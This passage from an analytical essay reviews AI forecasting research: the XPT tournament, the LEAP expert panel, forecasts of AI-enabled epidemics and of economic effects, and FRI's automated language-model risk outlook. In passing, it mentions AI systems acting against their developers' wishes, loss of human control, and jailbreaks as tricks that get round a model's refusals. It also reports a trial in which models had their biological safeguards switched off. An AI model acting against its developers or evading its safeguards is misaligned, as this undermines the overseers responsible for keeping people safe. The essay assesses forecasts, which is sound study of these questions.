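The ranking's good marks for company leaders need the most caution. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's head, predicted that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months. Mowshowitz's *Yes, AI Continues to Make Rapid Progress*, written that September, put the real figure at about 40% of all code and 20% to 25% of code that went into production. *2025 in AI predictions* includes a milder verdict, that Amodei was probably wrong but the true figure might have been pretty high. Todd's rule would have given the prediction until September 2026 to come true. That much leeway may be good enough for someone who wants to know the general direction of AI, but a government that had planned its training budget for programmers around the original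 date would have been badly wrong. Todd also worked out the allowance after seeing the results, and it may not hold for the next 18 months.

### From missed benchmarks to forecasts of extinction

The Forecasting Research Institute tested whether better forecasters were more or less worried about extinction, since either pattern would be a reason to move towards their view. It divided XPT participants into quarters by their accuracy on the resolved questions and compared their median estimates of risk by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and the long-run risk estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Participants who were best at predicting other people's answers had been less worried than the rest, but those who were best at predicting events had not.

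A real link could still exist. Even if all 169 participants had answered everything, a correlation weaker than about 0.15 would not have been statistically significant at the usual threshold. Luck on 38 questions also obscures differences in forecasting skill, which makes any true correlation look smaller. The accuracy scores also combine questions about AI with questions about hydrogen prices and nuclear weapons, and someone who is good at forecasting hydrogen prices may have no special insight into whether people can control AI.

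The AI questions are more directly relevant to the dispute. Superforecasters' skill at forecasting geopolitics has so far not carried over well to forecasting the speed of AI progress, which weakens one reason for preferring their estimates.

But underestimating how fast AI would progress explains only part of a low estimate of extinction. Suppose the benchmark results persuade the sceptical forecaster in the illustrative three-step chain that AI far more capable than people is certain to exist by 2100, instead of 40% likely. Her estimate of extinction rises only from 0.375% to 0.94%, because her estimates for the other two steps have not changed. The XPT superforecasters responded similarly when FRI asked them to assume AGI by 2070, and their estimate stayed well below the AI specialists'. The experts also underestimated AI progress, so they have reason to raise their own estimates too,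 and the gap might not shrink at all.

The worried side's strongest reply is that speed affects the later steps too. The sceptics in the 2023 study were counting on a long wait before AI could take charge, and on people heeding early warnings. If AI takes only weeks to reach a level forecast for 2030, people have much less time to respond. The reply seems right to the extent that the sceptics' confidence depended on having plenty of time. It does not affect their doubts about whether an AI would have a reason to kill people or could reach everyone on remote islands.

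Sceptics can also question how much the tests measure. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (November 2026), argues that benchmarks favour neat tasks that a computer can mark over the messy tasks of real work. He points to data from inside OpenAI and Google, where AI handles much shorter tasks than extrapolations from METR's chart imply. From June to October 2026, the length of task that AI could do inside OpenAI with an 80% success rate grew much more slowly than those extrapolations or *AI 2027* predicted. If Naam is right, a forecaster could have been wrong about test scores but roughly right about what AI can do in practice.

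The revenue figures count against the stronger versions of his argument, because businesses are paying for AI faster than superforecasters expected. The results in mathematics also count against them. But extinction would require AI to do a great deal in the physical world, and the XPT's climate questions give reason for caution about forecasts of that kind. Experts who correctly expected faster progress in software also expected far too much from industrial plants. Using the benchmark results to support the specialists' 3% estimate of extinction risk means assuming that their judgment about software extends to weapons, factories and armies.

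The XPT's next large set of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he has, the superforecasters will score 0.98 and the experts 0.83. If he hasn't, both groups will score close to zero. FRI will also be able to check whether people who forecast well over five to eight years hold different views on extinction from those who don't. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away, with separate records for machine-learning researchers, superforecasters and prediction markets. These tournaments would provide evidence much sooner, but the paper treats extending such track records to distant questions as an unsolved problem.

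## The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel since 2025

FRI already runs something close to the short-range tournaments that the review recommends. In LEAP, it has asked the same people five or six questions about AI roughly once a month since June 2025, and it plans to continue for at least three years. It also repeats old questions to see who has changed their mind.

### Who answers

Murphy and colleagues built lists of candidates in four fields. For computer science, they chose highly cited researchers from different age groups and people who had written top-rated conference papers. The economics list covered prominent economists and economists who study AI, and the industry list covered people who had worked on the largest models or at the best-funded AI companies. For policy, FRI approached research staff at think tanks such as Brookings and RAND. Invitees could recommend other people, who had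 to qualify for one of the lists or have enough academic citations.

| Field | People on FRI's lists | Took part | Share | Final panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 719 | 61 | 8.5% | 76 |
| Economics | 773 | 66 | 8.5% | 68 |
| Industry | 1,640 | 57 | 3.5% | 76 |
| Policy | 881 | 96 | 10.9% | 119 |
| Total | 4,013 | 280 | 7.0% | 339 |

The final panel has more members than joined from the lists, apparently because some came by recommendation. The split between fields also differs because FRI re-sorted everyone by current job. The shares only roughly indicate the response rate because FRI sampled at random from some of the longer sources.

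A low response rate does little harm if the people who accept think like the people who decline, so Murphy and colleagues compared respondents with invitees. They found two large differences. About 28% of respondents had ties to effective altruism, against 14% of invitees, and only 8% worked at a leading AI lab, against 18% of invitees. They corrected for this with raking, a standard method in opinion polling that adjusts respondents' weights for one characteristic at a time, repeatedly, until the weighted sample roughly matches the invitee list on all of them. After raking, people with ties to effective altruism made up 12% of the first wave and lab staff 16%, and the main results hardly changed.

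Raking corrects the mix of groups in the panel, but not differences within a group between people who respond and people who don't. If the lab employees who expect AI to transform everything by 2028 are too busy for surveys, giving more weight to colleagues who replied will not add the missing opinions. Only 20 of the 339 experts worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia.

The panel also includes 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public. FRI pays experts $2,000 a year for completing all twelve surveys and superforecasters $1,000, although superforecasters spend about twice as long on each. Members of the public get $8 a survey. Most of them had worked hard on earlier FRI projects, so they are probably more diligent than the average American, even after FRI weighted them by age, income, education and party.

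The number of experts completing the survey fell by 23% between the first and second waves, then by 4% between the second and third. 264 experts and superforecasters answered both the first wave and the eighth, nine months later, which is enough to track how the same people's views changed.

### How panelists express doubt

For most quantities, each panelist gives three numbers, which she thinks the outcome has a 25%, 50% and 75% chance of falling below, respectively. For the share of American work hours in which people will use generative AI in 2030, the median expert gave 9%, 18% and 28%.

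The experts also disagreed with each other. A quarter of them gave a middle number of 9% or less, and another quarter gave 30% or more. Murphy and colleagues separate this disagreement from each expert's own doubt with a standard formula:

total variance = average of the experts' own variances + variance of the experts' average forecasts

If one expert expects 10% and another 30%, each with a standard deviation of 5 points, the variance within each forecast is 25 and the variance between the two forecasts is 100. Disagreement therefore accounts for 80% of the total variance of 125. It accounted for 47% on the real question about work hours, and 51% across all the questions of this type in the first three waves.

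Even an official who knew which expert to trust would therefore eliminate only about half the variance. The calculation involves some guesswork because FRI infers each expert's full probability distribution from three numbers. But it suggests that an official who consults a single confident adviser will miss a lot of doubt that the adviser would admit to if asked for a range.

### A share that FRI reported as a probability

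In the first wave, FRI described three ways AI might develop by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and can write decent short stories but not good novels. Household robots can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks, outperforms any human software engineer and develops new cures for cancer. The moderate scenario lies between these two. FRI told panelists to consider what AI could do cheaply and reliably, not how widely people would use it.

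FRI then asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. The average expert answered 23% for rapid and 28% for slow, which leaves 49% for moderate. But FRI's report of 10 November 2025 described the 23% as the chance that the average expert gave the rapid scenario.

Two invented forecasters show the difference:

- Ana is certain that panelists will still be arguing in 2030, and that 23% of them will choose "rapid".
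- Ben sees a 20% chance of breakthroughs so obvious that 95% of panelists choose "rapid", and an 80% chance that only 5% do. His average is 0.2 × 95% + 0.8 × 5% = 23%.

Ana and Ben both answer 23% to FRI's question, but Ana thinks there is no chance that most panelists will call progress rapid, while Ben thinks there is a 20% chance. An official cannot tell from their answers who holds which view.

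Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum raised objections within days. The first was that respondents had to choose the best match from three options, so someone who expected AI to stall completely would still have to pick "slow". An FRI researcher agreed that the report should say "best matching", but defended presenting the results as probabilities by appealing to intersubjective resolution, in which a panel's later judgment settles the question.

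This defence has some merit. The 23% can be read as the chance that a randomly chosen panelist in 2030 will say "rapid", which would equal the chance of rapid progress if all the panelists agreed by then. But people disagree even about the present. According to the FRI researcher, some respondents thought AI had already reached the slow scenario in 2025, while the critic who raised the first complaint thought that scenario was close to human-level AI.

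On 20 November, the same critic pointed out that FRI had asked for a share of votes, not a probability. Another commenter, titotal, persuaded FRI that it had made an error. By 2 December, FRI had reworded the report to state that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario. FRI also corrected its launch post, according to the comments under it. Copies of the first release with the old wording are still online, so anyone quoting the 23% should check which version they have.

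FRI handled the correction well, though its own review should have caught the mistake. The mistake does not affect the other forecasts from the first three waves. It matters most to readers who want to know how likely the panel thinks rapid progress is, because the question did not measure that.

### Ten waves of questions

| Wave | When panelists answered | Main subject |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Summer 2025 | AI progress in general |
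| 2 | 18 August to 15 September 2025 | Science and medicine |
| 3 | Autumn 2025 | Adoption and effects on society |
| 4 | 20 November to 20 December 2025 | AI research and development |
| 5 to 7 | Between Waves 4 and 8 | Security and geopolitics, the economy, robotics |
| 8 | 20 April to 11 May 2026 | Timelines and long-term impact |
| 9 | 19 May to 10 June 2026 | Major risks |
| 10 | 16 June to 7 July 2026 | Benefits |

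In the early waves, experts expected AI to spread quickly without taking over. They forecast that people will use generative AI in 18% of work hours by 2030, up from about 4.1% in November 2024. FRI had shown panelists a starting figure of 2%, from an earlier version of the research behind the 4.1% estimate. Their forecast was nine times the figure they saw but only about four times the better estimate, and some might have gone higher if they had seen the better one.

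Experts also expected AI to use 7% of America's electricity in 2030 and 12% in 2040, up from about 1%. The 2030 figure is one and a half times what all the country's data centres use today. A quarter of experts expected AI's share to exceed 20% by 2040, according to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025). Those who expected less cited more efficient chips, a possible investment bubble, and the difficulty of getting permits and building power lines. Those who expected more thought that efficiency would lead companies to run more AI.

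Experts disagreed more about science. The median expert gave AI a 10% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2027, a 20% chance by 2030 and a 60% chance by 2040. For 2040, a quarter of experts gave 30% or less and a quarter gave 81% or more. Some skeptics thought such problems needed new concepts that current AI could not invent. Others pointed to the prize rules, which require at least two years between publication and an award. That wait also applies to the proofs that AI systems produced in 2026.

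The median expert thought AI-discovered drugs would account for 25% of sales of recently approved drugs in America in 2040, up from 1.6% in 2027. Experts also expected about 30% of papers in physics, materials science and medicine to involve AI by 2030, ten times the share in 2022. They forecast a 75% score on the FrontierMath test by 2030, which AI systems have already surpassed.

Murphy and colleagues compared the public with experts on 68 forecasts where it was clear whether a higher or lower number meant more AI progress. The public expected less progress than experts in 71% of them and more in 21%.

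Wave 5 included a question about when AI would beat superforecasters on ForecastBench. Good Judgment has an interest in the answer to that question, since its business depends on superforecasters. In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, it argues that FRI's blog post on the wave left out important nuance from the full report. Still, this was the second time in about four months that critics had faulted how FRI summarised a wave.

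### AGI in 2050, and what the company heads say

In Wave 8, FRI asked about AGI under a definition much stricter than most people would use. AGI had to be a commercially available system that could outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. In each occupation, it had to do so on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. AGI would count as having arrived once more than half of LEAP panelists agreed that such a system existed.

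The median expert gave an 80% chance of this happening before 2100. Assuming it did, the median expert's middle date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a middle date of 2047.

Headlines that give 2050 as the experts' date for AGI leave out the assumption behind that date. Multiplying the 80% by the conditional probabilities gives roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the experts' overall probability probably passes 50% in the late 2050s. These figures are approximate because the medians come from separate answers, possibly given by different people.

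Heads of AI companies have given much earlier dates. Murphy and colleagues collected many of these claims, which appear here next to the panel's closest forecasts.

| Who | Claim | Closest panel forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic, January 2025 | AI better than almost all humans at almost all things by 2026 or 2027 | About 20% chance of AGI by 2039 |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI, January 2025 | AGI probably during Donald Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029 | About 20% chance of AGI by 2039 |
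| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind, August 2025 | AGI in perhaps five to ten years, possibly nearer five | About 20% chance of AGI by 2039 |
| Dario Amodei, May 2025 | AI could raise unemployment to 10–20% in one to five years | 2% growth in white-collar jobs from January 2025 to December 2030 |
| Elon Musk, xAI, August 2025 | Agreed that AI and robots would replace all jobs by 2030 | 2% growth in white-collar jobs over the same period |

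Some of the gap comes from definitions. "Almost all things" allows for exceptions, but FRI's definition of AGI would not be met if AI failed to outperform someone at the 90th percentile in even one non-physical profession. Amodei's date of 2027 and the panel's date of 2050 could therefore both be right. Murphy and colleagues warn that the leaders' claims and the panel's questions are not directly comparable.

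Different definitions can't explain the disagreement about jobs. The experts expected white-collar work to keep growing, but by less than the 6.8% that the recent trend would have produced. FRI did not ask them how much of the slowdown AI would cause, a question it covered in a separate survey. Hassabis's definition of AGI, which requires all the cognitive abilities humans have, is also demanding, yet he expects AGI well before the panel does.

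One expert who expected slower change argued that AI would run into bottlenecks that become visible only when everything around them speeds up, just as a blocked Suez Canal would cost far more during a shipping boom. Another thought that major systems take longer than four or five years to change, whatever AI can do. Both arguments are stronger against Amodei's claim about unemployment than against his claim about what AI will be able to do in a laboratory.

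Company leaders see unreleased systems, but they also have to attract investors, and predicting an early date helps them do that. Murphy and colleagues found only small differences between the four groups of experts, few of them statistically significant. This counts somewhat against the leaders, because industry panelists should expect faster progress than academics if inside knowledge explains the leaders' confidence. However, the panel has so few people from the leading labs that a real difference in their forecasts could easily go unnoticed.

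The panel has underestimated progress on several tests and Amodei has overestimated it on coding, so neither side's record justifies simply adopting its dates. Officials also don't have to choose between 2027 and 2050, because even the more cautious side gives a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, on a strict definition. That is already enough to matter for decisions about pensions, power stations or the education of children now in primary school.

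### Risks and benefits

FRI first asked the panel about catastrophe in Wave 9. The highest forecasts were for a much less severe event, one driven by AI that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. FRI reports that the median expert gave this a 62% chance, the median superforecaster 70% and the median member of the public 35%. Experts and superforecasters thought that if such an event happened, there was an even chance it would be by 2035. Most expected it to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks.

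A single plane crash can kill more than 50 people, so the 62% is not a forecast of disaster for humanity. It is still relevant to regulators, who will probably have to deal with a serious accident long before anyone knows who was right about extinction.

For catastrophe in FRI's usual sense, the death of more than 10% of humanity, panelists had to assume that AI progress by 2030 would be slow or rapid. The median expert gave these chances of a catastrophe from AI:

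| By the end of | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The chance is more than twelve times higher under rapid progress for 2030, and five times higher for both later dates. Forecasters who were worried about AI and those who weren't agreed that this was because faster progress leaves society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would come first and prompt governments to act.

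To combine these numbers into the panel's overall estimate of the probability of catastrophe from AI, FRI would need the probability of each scenario, which can't be derived from the 23% in Wave 1. If the estimate for the moderate scenario falls between those for the other two, the overall estimate for 2100 is between 2% and 10%.

The median expert also gave a 50% chance that America, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the American government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The suspension did not count because Anthropic had already released the models. The median expert expected cybercrime losses reported to the FBI to reach $70 billion in 2031 if AI progressed rapidly and $46 billion if it progressed slowly. Reported losses were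 nearly $21 billion in 2025. The median expert also gave about a 25% chance that two of the eight democracies among the ten largest economies would become authoritarian by 2040 if AI advanced rapidly.

Wave 10 covered the other side. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* gives the median expert's forecasts under the same two scenarios:

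| Outcome | Recent level | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 | 2.5 million (2023) | 1.65 million | 500,000 |
| American life expectancy in 2100 | 79 years (2023) | 85 years | 95 years |

If AI progressed rapidly, experts also expected advanced economies to grow by 5% in 2050, more than twice their recent rate. They expected a smaller rise in poorer economies' growth, from 4.4% in 2025 to about 6%. Some thought AI and robots would bring manufacturing back to rich countries, closing off poorer countries' usual route out of poverty. Experts expected little improvement in life satisfaction. The world average on a scale from 0 to 10 was 5.44 in 2025, and most median forecasts for 2040 were about 5.5 or 5.6.

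Forecasts from the two waves can be combined to roughly compare the risks and benefits of rapid AI progress. The median expert's probability of an AI catastrophe by 2050 rises from 1% to 5% under rapid progress. Since a catastrophe would kill at least 800 million people at today's population, the extra four percentage points amount to at least 32 million expected deaths. Rapid progress would also save about 1.15 million people from the three diseases in 2050, and at that rate it would take about 28 years to save 32 million. This comparison leaves out the gains from longer lives and higher incomes, which could be far larger. It also assumes that rapid progress causes the differences between the scenarios, though a world with rapid progress might differ in other ways too.

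### Why experts and superforecasters mostly agree here

In the XPT, AI specialists estimated a chance of extinction from AI about eight times as high as superforecasters did. On LEAP, the two groups usually give similar median forecasts.

| Question | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI's share of American electricity in 2030 | 7% | 6% |
| AI's share of American electricity in 2040 | 12% | 10% |
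| Capacity of the world's largest data centres in 2030 | 92 GW | 86 GW |
| AI-discovered drugs' share of recently approved drug sales in 2040 | 25% | 45% |
| AI completes eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time | 2030 | 2028 |
| AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | 2050 | 2047 |
| Major harm event from AI by 2050 | 62% | 70% |
| Major government restricts an AI release by 2030 | 50% | 50% |

The data-centre forecasts come from Wave 4. After that wave, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that when experts and superforecasters differed, experts tended to expect more progress. But by the spring of 2026, superforecasters forecast earlier dates than experts for both AGI and long software tasks.

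Differences in the questions probably explain most of the change. The XPT's biggest disagreements were about catastrophe and extinction, whereas LEAP has mostly asked about benchmarks, investment and adoption. Forecasters have data on the LEAP subjects, and the XPT groups' forecasts were also fairly close where they had data, including on AI's test scores for 2030. Agreement on electricity use in LEAP is therefore not evidence that the dispute about extinction is over.

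The different mix of experts also seems to matter, at least for forecasts of risk. About 42% of the XPT's experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, while people with any tie to the movement make up 12% of LEAP's experts after weighting. Reducing those panelists' weight by more than half did not visibly change the main results on LEAP's early questions. On catastrophe, however, the XPT's median AI specialist put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 12%, while LEAP's median expert put it at 10% even assuming rapid progress, and at 2% assuming slow progress. The 2% figure is almost the same as the XPT superforecasters' 2.13%. LEAP's experts include economists and policy researchers as well as AI specialists, so the two expert groups are not equivalent.

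The gap between superforecasters and experts has also changed over time, mainly because superforecasters changed their minds. In 2022, their median date for advanced AI was 14 years later than the AI specialists', and in 2026 their date for AGI was three years earlier than the experts'. The two studies used different definitions, so their dates can't be compared with each other, but within each study both groups used the same definition. LEAP also put the same question to some people twice. In summer 2025, superforecasters most often expected AI to be a "technology of the decade" by 2040, comparable to credit cards. Nine months later, according to the Forecasting Research Institute, they most often chose "technology of the century", comparable to electricity, as the experts already had.

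The best test would be to compare the two groups' forecasts of catastrophe, on which they disagreed in 2022, but the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of Wave 9 gives those figures only for the median expert. Superforecasters' higher estimate for the smaller harm event doesn't show whether the groups still disagree about catastrophe, because someone can expect an AI accident that kills 50 people and still think it almost impossible for AI to kill 800 million. Agreement about timing doesn't show this either, since the XPT groups still disagreed about extinction when FRI asked them to assume that AGI would arrive by 2070.

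## Forecasts on biological risk and the economy, and automated risk tracking

A panel's estimate of the risk from AI does not by itself help officials choose between policies such as a screening law and a training grant. Two FRI studies come closer to informing such choices, one on human-caused epidemics and one on the American economy. In September 2026, FRI also began publishing risk forecasts from language models, which can answer far more questions than a human panel.

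### What safeguards against an epidemic might buy

Biosecurity specialists worry that language models could help untrained people do laboratory work that now takes years to learn. *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a July 2025 study for which FRI recruited 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists with strong records in geopolitical forecasting. Of the experts, 78% had a doctorate and 59% said they knew both biosecurity and laboratory biology. FRI asked participants to estimate the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028.

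The median expert put the annual risk at 0.3%, or about one such epidemic every 330 years. FRI then described 13 things that AI might be able to do by early 2026 and asked what the risk would be given each one. The median expert's forecast was 1.5%, or one epidemic every 67 years, if an AI matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about troubleshooting experiments. The generalists gave similar answers.

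Most participants thought AI would not match the virologists until after 2030. Within months of the survey, FRI and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found that OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. AI had probably also reached another of the abilities, giving strong answers to long written questions about biological threats.

FRI also asked the experts what two safeguards would achieve together if AI had enabled half of all non-experts to produce live influenza virus. Under the first, developers would keep the most capable models private and protect them against jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting round a model's refusals. Under the second, major economies would require companies that sell synthetic DNA to check their customers and orders.

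| Situation | Median expert's annual risk |
|---|---|
| No assumptions | 0.3% |
| AI makes half of non-experts able to produce the virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with both safeguards | 0.4% |

On these figures, AI adds 0.95 percentage points of risk a year and the safeguards remove 0.85, about nine-tenths of it. FRI defines an epidemic as one that kills at least 100,000 people, so the safeguards save at least 0.0085 × 100,000 = 850 lives a year on average. If governments were willing to spend $10 million to prevent a death (a round number for illustration), the safeguards would be worth $8.5 billion a year worldwide, and more if the typical epidemic would kill millions.

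All of this applies only if AI gives that many people the ability. Someone who thinks there is a 20% chance of that should count 170 lives a year instead of 850, plus whatever the safeguards would save in the other 80% of cases. The 0.4% is for both measures together, so a government that can pass a screening law but can't stop developers from releasing their models openly doesn't know how much of the benefit it would get.

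The condition for the 1.5% forecast has since come true, but a later survey suggests that experts don't now put the risk that high. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a survey that FRI ran some months after o3 had matched the virologists, with 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. Their median forecast for a human-caused outbreak in 2028 was again 0.3%, although the new question also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion of damage, which should have raised the answers slightly. The two samples differ, and some of the forecasters may not have heard about o3. But people may also overestimate how much a new ability will alarm them once it arrives, which would be a problem for any policy that relies on conditional forecasts.

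FRI ran the later survey because Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, was running a randomised trial of whether language models help novices do laboratory work, as the experts feared. For eight weeks, 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks with little instruction. Half could use only the internet, and the others could also use language models from mid-2025, some with their biological safeguards switched off. The table shows the share of novices who completed all three of the most important tasks.

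| | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists' median forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters' median forecast | 8% | 16% |
| All forecasters' median | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Of the 153 people, split about evenly, roughly five succeeded without the models and four with them. These numbers are too small to rule out a modest benefit, but they are hard to reconcile with the doubling that the median forecaster expected. The superforecasters' predictions were the most accurate and the virologists' the least, but the differences between the groups of forecasters weren't statistically significant because the groups were so small.

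The experts in the first study underestimated what AI could do on a written test, and most of those in the second overestimated how much it would help people do laboratory work. Forecasts in the 2022 tournament were similarly too low for software and too high for industrial plants. Officials should probably discount written tests somewhat as evidence of danger, but not ignore them, because developers have since built better models than those used in the trial.

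Parry and colleagues report that, of the 65 forecasters who returned after the trial, 26 lowered their forecast of an outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The forecasters also said that if the trial were repeated with newer models, their median would rise to 0.7% if 25% of novices succeeded with AI and only 5% without it, and to 1.3% if half succeeded. They expected only 7% to succeed with AI in 2026 and 11% in 2030. A government could fund the repeat to test these expectations, but most questions in this field can't be tested this way.

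### Growth and jobs

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), a working paper of the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, reports a survey conducted between October 2025 and February 2026. FRI's researchers and their co-authors contacted 4,866 experts and got usable answers from 69 economists, 27 people in the AI industry and 25 in AI policy. They also surveyed 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey took about eight hours, and experts were paid $100 an hour. The economists who took part were younger, more often European and less cited than those invited, and the paper's main results adjust for experience and region.

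Participants forecast the economy overall and then under three scenarios of AI progress by 2030 (slow, moderate and rapid), which were much like those in LEAP's first wave. On average, the economists gave slow progress a 38.6% chance, moderate progress 47.4% and rapid progress 14.0%. Superforecasters gave rapid progress 12.6%.

| Median economist's forecast | Overall | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
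| Growth in GDP per year, 2025–2029 | 2.5% | 2.0% | 2.6% | 3.3% |
| Unemployment, 2030 | 5% | 5% | 5% | 6% |
| Unemployment, 2050 | 5% | 5% | 6% | 6% |
| Workers' share of economic output, 2050 | 50% | 52% | 50% | 45% |
| Median household income, 2050 | $93,175 | $91,864 | $95,142 | $100,000 |

The overall forecast of 2.5% growth is higher than eight of the nine official and private forecasts that Karger and colleagues looked up, but barely above the average for 2021 to 2025. In the rapid scenario, the economists expected growth of 3.5% a year by the late 2040s, and the people working in AI expected 5.3%. Both forecasts are far below the roughly 30% that some writers on AI have discussed. The economists most often explained their forecasts by saying that new technology spreads slowly, as electricity and personal computers did.

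The unemployment rate hardly changes in these forecasts, but it counts only people who are looking for work. Labour force participation, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, changes much more. It is now 62%, and the median economist expected it to fall to 59.2% by 2050 under slow progress, mostly because the population is ageing, and to 55.0% under rapid progress. Among about 270 million Americans aged 16 and over, that gap of 4.2 points comes to 11 million people, which Karger and colleagues round to 10 million lost jobs. They warn that the two scenarios would differ in other ways too. Some of the 10 million might also have left work by choice, since the same economists expect households to be richer.

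The economists were much less certain about their forecasts under rapid AI progress. Karger and colleagues pooled each economist's full range of outcomes and found about a one-in-seven chance that labor force participation would be below 45% in 2050. A treasury that planned only for the median forecast of 55% would be unprepared for that outcome.

### Whether the economists disagree about AI or about its effects

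Cunningham (2025) thought that economists disagree mainly about how good AI will become. If so, better forecasts of AI progress would reduce their disagreement. Karger and colleagues tested this by splitting the total variance of the economists' forecasts into four parts, just as LEAP's researchers separated each expert's own uncertainty from disagreement between experts.

| Source of variance | GDP growth, 2025–2029 | Labour force participation, 2050 |
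|---|---|---|
| Each economist's doubt about outcomes within a scenario | 78.7% | 56.7% |
| Disagreement about outcomes within a scenario | 16.1% | 39.7% |
| Each economist's doubt about which scenario will happen | 4.9% | 3.5% |
| Disagreement about which scenario will happen | 0.3% | 0.2% |

The first row includes doubt about everything that affects growth, such as recessions and trade wars, as well as AI. The comparison relevant to Cunningham's claim is between the second and fourth rows, where the disagreement is almost entirely about outcomes.

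A quarter of the economists gave rapid progress a chance of 6.7% or less, and another quarter gave it 20% or more. Their median growth forecasts for slow and rapid progress differ by only 1.3 points, so moving 13 points of probability from slow to rapid progress adds less than 0.2 points to expected growth. But the middle half of their forecasts for growth under rapid progress spans 1.6 points, from 2.9% to 4.5%.

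But the result depends on the economists' view that even rapid progress would change growth only modestly. For someone who expects rapid progress to bring growth of 30% a year, the same 13 points of probability would add nearly four points to expected growth, and disagreement about AI would matter a great deal. Cunningham could therefore still be right about the wider argument between economists and people who expect explosive growth, few of whom seem to have been in the sample.

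Karger and colleagues also acknowledge that bundling writing, coding and robotics into each scenario is a weakness. Two economists who both assumed the "rapid" scenario may have pictured different AI capabilities, so some of their apparent disagreement about economics may be about AI. However, the written reasons suggest that most people pictured quick progress in cognitive work and slower progress in robotics. The survey also displayed historical data prominently, which may have kept forecasts close to past values.

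### Which policies they would support

Participants also judged six policies for America. The percentages are for people who would adopt the policy with at most minor changes.

| Policy | Economists | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining for displaced workers, up to $25,000 a year for two years | 71.8% | 78.5% |
| Unemployment benefit of 75% of salary for up to 18 months after automation | 62.3% | 64.0% |
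| Federal spending of 0.4% of GDP a year on AI research and infrastructure | 55.8% | 44.6% |
| Basic income of $1,000 a month for every adult | 37.4% | 47.9% |
| A tax on heavy users of electricity for AI, paid out to consumers | 30.5% | 55.2% |
| A guaranteed federal job at $15 an hour or more | 13.7% | 57.1% |

The economists' preferences don't follow from their forecasts. They expected a job guarantee to raise labor force participation more than any other policy, but they liked it least. They expected better unemployment benefits to have no effect on growth or participation, but most supported them anyway, some because they thought the benefits would help keep society stable. They expected retraining to add only about 0.1 percentage points to growth and 0.5 to participation in 2030. Several economists doubted that retraining could keep up if AI advanced rapidly, but the question about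 support didn't specify how fast AI would advance.

The public's forecasts for growth and participation were close to the economists', yet the public was four times as likely to support a job guarantee. Better forecasts are unlikely to settle a disagreement like that. Officials can use the study to see what economists expect a policy to do, but the economists' support for a policy is a separate opinion about what governments ought to do.

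### The Automated AI Risk Outlook

Both studies took months, and AI changed while FRI was running them. FRI launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO) on 11 September 2026 to try to keep up. According to FRI's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), AIRO puts the questions to four of the most capable language models and publishes the median of their answers on a dashboard. FRI picks the models by their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI, and takes only one from each family. The first four were GPT-6 Astra, Fable 5.1, Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro.

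The models forecast catastrophes on the scale that FRI's other studies use, over periods from six months to the end of the century. They also forecast the loss of human control, and smaller harms from epidemics, cyberattacks and AI systems that act against their developers' wishes. An event reaches a given level of smaller harm if it causes enough deaths, illness or financial damage, such as 100,000 deaths or $220 billion of damage. The models' forecasts at launch appear here beside those of LEAP's human experts, who answered similar questions in May and June.

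| Catastrophe | Language models | LEAP experts |
|---|---|---|
| From AI, by 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% |
| From AI, by 2050 | 6% | 2% |
| From AI, by 2100 | 12.3% | 5% |
| From any cause, by 2050 | 8.5% | 4.2% |
| From any cause, by 2100 | 19% | 10% |

The language models' risk estimates for the longer periods are two to three times as high as the experts', and they attribute more of the total to AI. Neither set of forecasts can be scored yet for those periods, so the gap doesn't show which is better.

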